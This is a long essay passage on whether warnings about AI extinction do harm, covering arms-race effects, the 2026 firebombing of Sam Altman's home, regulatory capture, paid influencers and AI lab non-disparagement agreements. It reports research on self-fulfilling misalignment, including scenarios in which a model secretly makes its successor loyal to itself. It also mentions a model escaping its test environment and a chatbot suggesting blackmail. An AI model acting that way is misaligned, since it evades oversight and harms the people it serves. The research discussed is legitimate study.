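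The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. That is a little too strong. According to the news site The Record, American officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. More such reviewers, including independent cryptographers sworn to secrecy, would address much of the complaint without telling attackers anything.

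The announcement was still an idea hazard, because every rival laboratory now knows there is something to find. The companies seem to have expected others to find it anyway, since they pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. If a secret will soon leak, keeping it is less useful than getting a head start on repairs.

### Do warnings speed up the race?

Some critics of alarm argue that warnings make the danger worse by encouraging more people to build advanced AI. People who hear that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also infer that it could be powerful enough to win a war or dominate an industry. Each ambitious company or government then fears that somebody worse will build it first.

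History gives some support to the concern that warning about a technology can speed up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about extinction from AI for some two decades, and Altman wrote in 2023 that he had probably done more than anyone to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, because he got many people interested in it. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google would do with the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because of their own worries about safety. Szilard's warning to Roosevelt also helped to start a race against a German atomic bomb that Germany never came close to building.

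The size of the effect is a guess, because nobody can know what would have happened without the warnings. It was probably largest when few people took advanced AI seriously. Investors and generals can now see for themselves what the models do, so they would learn little from another warning. Keeping quiet would mainly affect people who are not in the race, such as voters and the governments of smaller countries, who are among those most likely to demand restraint.

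The effect of a warning also depends on its content. Warning that an enemy will use AI against us encourages a race, but warning that nobody knows how to control AI gives leaders a reason not to race, because the winner would lose control as well. Some leaders will notice only that AI is powerful, or will trust themselves to be more careful than their rivals. But public warnings help create the common knowledge that rivals need before they can agree to slow down.

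### Panic and violence

Another objection is that alarm causes panic. Sociologists who study disasters, starting with Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s, have found that crowds rarely panic, even in fires and earthquakes. AI may be different because people frightened of it have no obvious way to get safe, unlike people in a fire, who can head for the door. Still, the steady poll results of 2026 look more like settled worry than panic. Violence by a few individuals is a more serious concern, and an attack on Altman's home in April 2026 made it pressing.

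At about 4 a.m. on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was hurt.

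The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that officers found the man with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning". The document called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors allege that in it he wrote of "our impending extinction" and admitted trying to kill Altman.

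Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges that include attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer blames acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and who they thought might be an accomplice, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

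Commentators often mention two shootings alongside this attack, but neither has a clear link to fear of extinction. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Nolan reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. A few days before the fire, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

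People disagreed at once about what had caused the attack on Altman's home. In a blog post that day, Altman mentioned an "incendiary article" and added that "words have power too", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The article was a long *New Yorker* profile that asked whether the public could trust him. After an editor objected that Altman had implied the article was responsible, he soon said he regretted some of his wording, The Spokesman-Review reported.

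Others blamed the attack on people who warn of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some of the conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said that such ideas "do have consequences", as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, according to Wright's *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, concluded from some of the suspect's online posts that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period.

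The AI Daily Brief summarises a more philosophical version from the writer Jordan Shatal, who asks what moral framework would let someone who truly expects extinction do no more than write opinion pieces. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. If AI is likely to kill everyone, preventing it is worth almost any cost.
2. Violence against AI executives is a cost that might help prevent it.
3. So people who sincerely believe the warnings have reason to commit violence.

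The second premise is weak. Killing an executive would leave the company, its models and all its rivals in place, and it would probably make politicians less willing to listen to people asking for safety laws. However, Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* reports that Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told CNN that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. That finding is about some past movements, and it would not justify murder even if it applied to this one. The first premise is also too strong, because most moral traditions forbid killing even when the stakes are very high.

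An unstable reader may not think any of this through, so warnings could still contribute to violence, but this happens very rarely. If Jain's survey is right, more than 40 million American voters think extinction from AI is likely, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. If a few crimes were enough to condemn an opinion, nobody could criticise health insurers either, since a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024 and some people online called the accused a hero.

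American law sets a far higher bar for punishing speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of lawbreaking, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that argues for banning a technology falls far short of that standard, while a list of executives' addresses with a call to kill them comes much closer to meeting it.

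Wright accepts that some speech makes violence more likely, and thinks speakers can choose their words better if they understand how this happens. But he sees no more reason to blame Yudkowsky's arguments than the impression that rich opponents of regulation are keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. His alternative explanation is as speculative as the theories it answers, as he more or less admits. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* adds that Altman and other AI chief executives have themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, so they share the blame if such language is reckless.

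OpenAI's staff were divided. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. After reading Lehane's full interview, he softened his objection, saying Lehane had acknowledged in it that there were legitimate reasons to question AI. Because Lehane threatened nobody, his remarks were counter-speech.

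Campaigners argue that silence would make violence more likely. PauseAI, which wants a halt to advanced AI development, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The suspect in the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years, one of which moderators flagged as ambiguous. Another group, Stop AI, says he stopped posting on its forum after it told him that talk of violence would get him banned. Both groups benefit if these accounts are believed. If they are accurate, the groups did discourage violence, but they had little influence over someone who could leave.

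### Training AI on stories about misaligned AI

One unusual argument against alarm is that it could make AI more dangerous. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text mostly shows AI lying to its makers and grabbing power, a model prompted to act as an AI assistant might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

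Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with hostile depictions of fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

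The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The researchers had based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar material, and wrote the synthetic documents to match these scenarios. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to see whether any effect would carry over.

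| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to matter, since removing it lowered both scores. But a model choosing at random would score 50%, so the first and third models were closer to choosing at random than to consistently preferring misconduct. Adding thousands of documents about misaligned AI for each article question raised the score on those questions by only six points and didn't change the score on the textbook questions. The filter removed novels and film plots along with news and research, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from people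 warning about AI.

Commercial models go through further training that turns them into assistants. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first model still chose misaligned actions 34% of the time on the article questions, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI did better than the first, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when the researchers added such text only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

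These models are far smaller than the ones companies sell. The researchers could afford only one training run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do over days of real work. The researchers left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that frontier developers now use. The effect could be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

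Even if the effect is large, it's a poor reason for people to stop warning about AI, because developers choose what their models learn from. Adding examples of good AI behavior worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of these examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and writing them required describing the harm. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training still gave most of the benefit, so a developer could do the same without asking journalists or novelists to keep quiet.

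## Who gains from warnings about AI, and who gains from doubt

People who argue about whether warnings about AI do harm soon begin to argue about who profits from them. Some critics say that AI companies talk up the risk of extinction to advertise their products, win rules that suit them and distract the public from the harms AI already causes. People who fear extinction say instead that companies profit when the public doubts the danger, and so have a motive to spread doubt, as tobacco firms spread doubt that smoking causes cancer. One company could do both, by telling investors that its technology will transform the world and legislators that it needs no new laws.

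### Warnings as advertising and distraction

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, contrasts AI with tobacco. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI executives do something new, according to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. They draw attention away from present harms by pointing to a far larger one in the future. His argument goes roughly like this:

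1. In early 2023, politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and laws like the European Union's AI Act threatened AI companies' profits.
2. Executives then warned of extinction, which made present problems look small and made the executives look like the only people who could control the technology.
3. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning. Seconds later she praised the American companies' voluntary rules, and some months afterwards she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

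The sequence also fits other explanations. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within the previous year, and scientists such as Hinton and Bengio had warned about AI, so von der Leyen had reasons to change her mind that were unrelated to any corporate strategy. Kayser-Bril sees duplicity because none of the executives who signed the pause letter, including Musk, paused. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed it. Kayser-Bril has no proof of a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting.

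Fear of AI also predates the companies' products. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to the writer Ted Chiang, who had traced worries about AI to Silicon Valley. It credits the theory to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2018. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they may still have commercial reasons for repeating it. A warning that AI has a 10% chance of ending the world also implies that the technology is powerful, which can appeal to investors who think mainly about the other 90%.

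AI company staff have less obvious reasons to join in the warnings. According to Fortune (2026), the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. But they asked for the tools, not for a slowdown, so signing put little of that value at risk.

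The best evidence for the charge that warnings about AI are marketing may be that Altman turned against licensing while his company kept warning about superintelligence. Someone who wanted publicity without a licensing law would act that way, although Altman may have come to worry more about China.

Critics can call warnings about AI a distraction without questioning anyone's motives, because a sincere warning can also crowd out other subjects. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editors of *Nature*, recounts that in 2023 they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

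Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts readers from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes their three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

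Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
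| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look true by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

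These results are evidence against the idea that readers can only worry about so much. But the participants had just read a few headlines, and years of coverage might affect people differently. The experiments also can't show what happens with politicians and foundations, whose time and money are limited. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

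### Regulatory capture through fear

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Safety rules can benefit large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Paperwork that costs $5 million a year hardly matters to a developer with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up, so the large developer may welcome it.

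In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about his fears regarding AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) summarises the accusation as a claim that Anthropic was fearmongering to win laws that would help it and bury smaller companies in paperwork. Anthropic had been the only major lab to endorse SB 53, a California law on safety reporting.

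SB 53 would be a poor way to hurt start-ups, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks could answer that one law prepares the way for stricter ones. Zeff doubts that a sophisticated strategy would involve making an enemy of the federal government, and Sacks called Anthropic a consistent "foe of the Trump administration". Zeff also heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech and thought it sounded genuine. That doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because people can sincerely believe in a rule that also makes them money.

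Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep learning team and now teaches and invests in AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block open-source projects that compete with them. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them or watch what people do with them, so any rule that requires developers to keep control of their models would burden open projects most and help their closed rivals. That is a reason to scrutinize such a rule, but the loss of control is real even if a competitor points it out.

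Ng compares this to nuclear power, saying that oil companies spent years creating fear of it and so held back a cleaner source of energy. If he is right, companies can profit from spreading fear as well as doubt. But an AI company that warns about AI creates fear of its own product as well as its rivals', while the oil companies were targeting a competing product. The AI company's warnings make commercial sense only if the rules hurt its rivals more.

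Many specialists worry about regulatory capture that leads to too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, whose main concerns were missing rules, weak rules, and rules that favour some goals too heavily. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. "Regulatory capture" can thus refer to opposite outcomes, and accusing a rival of one can help bring about the other. For example, a company that wants no rules gains if the public comes to see every safety law as Anthropic's scheme.

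### Manufactured doubt

In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." Tobacco companies only needed the safety of smoking to look like an open question, because legislators would then put off acting. The case against the companies eventually went beyond motive. Lawsuits brought out internal documents showing that they had known of the danger, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had defrauded the public.

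Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), feared that something similar could happen with AI. GCRI's *October Newsletter* (2018) compares AI with global warming because highly profitable industries drive both risks. In it, Baum introduces his paper on how people could use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He thought much of the scepticism at the time was honest, so he wrote the paper as a warning about the future, not an accusation.

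*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) puts most weight on stopping misinformation before it spreads, because psychologists have found that people tend to hold on to false beliefs even after someone corrects them. This approach works better for facts than for forecasts. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% is not denying an established fact, as cigarette companies did. Whoever decided which forecasts were too misleading to spread could also be mistaken, as Mill warned.

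False statements about what a law says are easier to judge. In 2024, some venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, would send start-up founders to jail. Zeff reports that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, listed this among many "misrepresentations" of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though that doesn't mean he believed the rumour.

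Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched for industry influence more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, funding research, retaliating against whistleblowers and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two team members labelled each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

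They found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles had none. Most often, companies tried to shape public debate and knowledge, or they broke existing laws or interpreted them in self-serving ways. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15 articles).

The totals are uncertain because they depend on the readers' judgment and on which articles were included. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen identical labels for just 21 articles and had no labels in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. Their definition is also broad enough to include a company saying publicly that a law would stifle innovation, which is taking part in a debate even if the claim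 is wrong.

The study offers some evidence against the charge that companies use talk of extinction to distract from present harms, though it was not designed to test it. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring justifications, and the danger of extinction was not among them. About a third of the Reuters stories date from the months around Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when talk of extinction was widespread. If companies were using that talk to fend off rules on present harms, some sign of it should have appeared. In public, they seem to have relied on arguments about economics and national rivalry, but news stories would not reveal what they said in private meetings.

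Cigarette companies denied in public what they knew in private. OpenAI and Anthropic have published warnings about their own technology, so none of this amounts to the tobacco strategy. A gap between departments does look familiar, though. Zeff reports that OpenAI's safety researchers often publish work on the risks of AI systems, while its policy staff lobbied against SB 53. OpenAI said it preferred uniform federal rules, a common position among businesses that operate in many states. That explanation would be easier to believe if the company also lobbied for a strong federal law.

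### Message testing and paid creators

Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". Some safety groups run such surveys and publish the results.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers think extinction did worst because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms to build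 demand for laws that reduce AI's risks more generally.

A campaigner can honestly mention the listener's concerns first if the campaigner shares them. But part of the paper supports Ng's complaint. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid stories, such as one about a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be. They still consider these stories useful for raising concern, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice tells the truth but benefits from a mistake the audience is likely to make.

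By 2026, campaigners had a way to bring catastrophe back into their messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then raising future catastrophes. It reports that this order worked with conservative and liberal men and women, although focus groups are too small to show how the whole country would respond.

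People promoting AI also study how to persuade the public. In *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), the public relations consultancy Teneo looks for the arguments most likely to win the British public over to AI. It says the right arguments can shift opinion enough to "make a material difference to our clients’ businesses".

Both sides also pay people with large online audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt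 with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

Sponsors' money does not always buy agreement. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" and wants his viewers to hear many opinions. The pursuit of views can also tempt people to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, but it flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

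Much of the safety movement's money comes from a few rich donors. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. This lends some support to the suspicion that the movement serves one company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI labs. But he sees a risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

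Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an industry-backed nonprofit with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose leaders describe light regulation as crucial to the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). As a nonprofit, Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

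On April 1, 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that the country needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* reports that Build American AI did. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign reportedly encouraged influencers to discuss the threat that Chinese AI posed to Americans' jobs, privacy and national security. So the industry's allies also appeal to fear, specifically the fear of losing the AI race.

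Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) concludes that someone has probably paid more than 80 influencers to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". The evidence is that many of the influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Only three of at least two dozen AI campaigns promoted articles that took a cautious view of AI.

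Tracking links are good evidence of who organised a campaign but weaker evidence of who paid for it. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has its own disputes with AI companies. Many of the articles also attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which does not fit a simple account of the AI industry opposing its critics.

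Paying creators silences nobody, but concealing the payment still does harm, because viewers can't allow for an interest they don't know about.

### What a speaker's interest shows

How much to allow for a speaker's interest in a claim depends on how likely they would have been to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then someone warns about it. The figures below are invented.

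| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Loses from alarm | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| Would warn regardless | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last speaker's warning is worthless as evidence, so the chance stays at 20% rather than falling. Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Likewise, a chip company's claim that AI is safe is weak evidence, but AI might still be safe.

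AI companies are hard to place in this table because a warning can attract investors and also invite regulation. It helps to ask what the speaker lost by making a particular statement. A paragraph in a company's prospectus about existential risk protects the company from lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what executives believe. A researcher who gives up valuable shares to speak is much closer to the third row.

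Nearly everyone in this dispute has some stake in it. Ng invests in AI companies, Birhane's laboratory relies on grants from foundations that want to hold technology companies to account, and safety groups depend on donors who fear catastrophe. Disqualifying speakers for having a stake would exclude almost all of them.

Evidence that did not depend on trusting either side settled the argument about smoking. From 1951, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed tens of thousands of British doctors and found that the smokers died of lung cancer far more often. An experiment on an AI model can also provide such evidence if other laboratories can repeat it, whether the first researcher works for Anthropic or for one of its critics. Forecasts of extinction cannot be tested this way, so people have to rely more on their judgement of the speaker. They would rely on it less if outsiders could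 see more of AI companies' own tests, but the employees who run those tests may have signed contracts that forbid them to describe the results.

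## Agreements that stop AI company staff from speaking

AI companies restrict what their staff say through confidentiality clauses, non-disparagement agreements and publication review. Headline writers tend to call all of these "NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements), but they cover different things.

A confidentiality clause forbids staff from revealing a company's non-public information, and it usually still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company, even if what they say is true or already public. Publication review requires staff to get approval before they publish research or give interviews, but only while they work at the company. The table shows how each one applies to three warnings.

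| Warning | Confidentiality | Non-disparagement | Publication review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee says, "I left because I don't trust this company with superintelligence" | Allows it | Blocks it | No longer applies |
| An employee reveals that a new model deceived its testers | Blocks it if the result is unpublished | Probably blocks it | Can block it |
| An employee writes a paper arguing from public evidence that AI could kill everyone | Allows it | Allows it if the paper doesn't criticise the company | Can block it |

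Most confidentiality clauses therefore don't cover a warning that contains no trade secret, but the other two restrictions still might. The test result is a harder case because a failed safety test may or may not count as a trade secret. American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

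Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what staff say. Non-disparagement terms are common in severance deals, where the departing employee gets extra money and the company avoids a public quarrel that it might be unable to win without revealing private facts about the employee. Publication review catches errors, trade secrets and dangerous methods, but it can also filter out unwelcome conclusions. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and that a manager had told authors to "strike a positive tone". Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him.

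### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested over several years, and vested units were pay that employees had already earned. But the exit terms required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI and another not to reveal that the agreement existed.

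Staff leaving OpenAI risked losing pay for work they had already done, whereas in a severance deal people agree to stay silent in exchange for money they would not otherwise get. The company also controlled the occasional sales where staff could cash in their units, so it could make someone's units nearly worthless without cancelling them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not promised to keep the agreement secret, he could tell people about it.

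Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on May 17. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. On May 22, Piper published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel equity. His signature weakens his claim that he didn't know about the clause but doesn't disprove it, since a chief executive can sign a long legal document without taking in every clause. Piper also found that when a departing employee asked for more time, the company replied that not signing could affect their equity. So at least some staff knew about the clause and were using it.

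Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and in June OpenAI agreed to let former staff sell their units on the same terms as current staff.

OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat of losing it was enough to get at least one departing researcher to sign. After OpenAI released him from the agreement, Jacob Hilton wrote that he had signed it on leaving about a year earlier only to keep his vested equity. OpenAI's intent is less clear. Lawyers copy aggressive clauses from one contract to the next, and a young company may not notice. But the secrecy term is hard to explain as protection for a trade secret, since it hid only the agreement itself.

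In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise concerns about safety.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, according to CryptoRank. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) incorrectly gives the total as 11. Six signatories withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter.

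The signatories argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, as Robson quotes them. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none, and never take away vested pay in retaliation for such criticism.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
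3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company could accept the first principle without revealing anything, since it only frees people to criticise. The last principle is much harder to accept because it lets individuals decide that the other processes have failed. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since one mistaken person among hundreds of staff could wrongly disclose confidential information. The signatories partly answered this by agreeing that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once a company has one. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline,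 but a company-run hotline meets only part of the second principle.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers for reporting securities violations. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

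If the whistleblowers described the agreements correctly, they had a strong case. A 2011 SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering firm, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no KBR employee who had been stopped from coming forward, so a company can break the rule just by how it words a contract. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not help someone who wanted to tell a newspaper that a model was dangerous.

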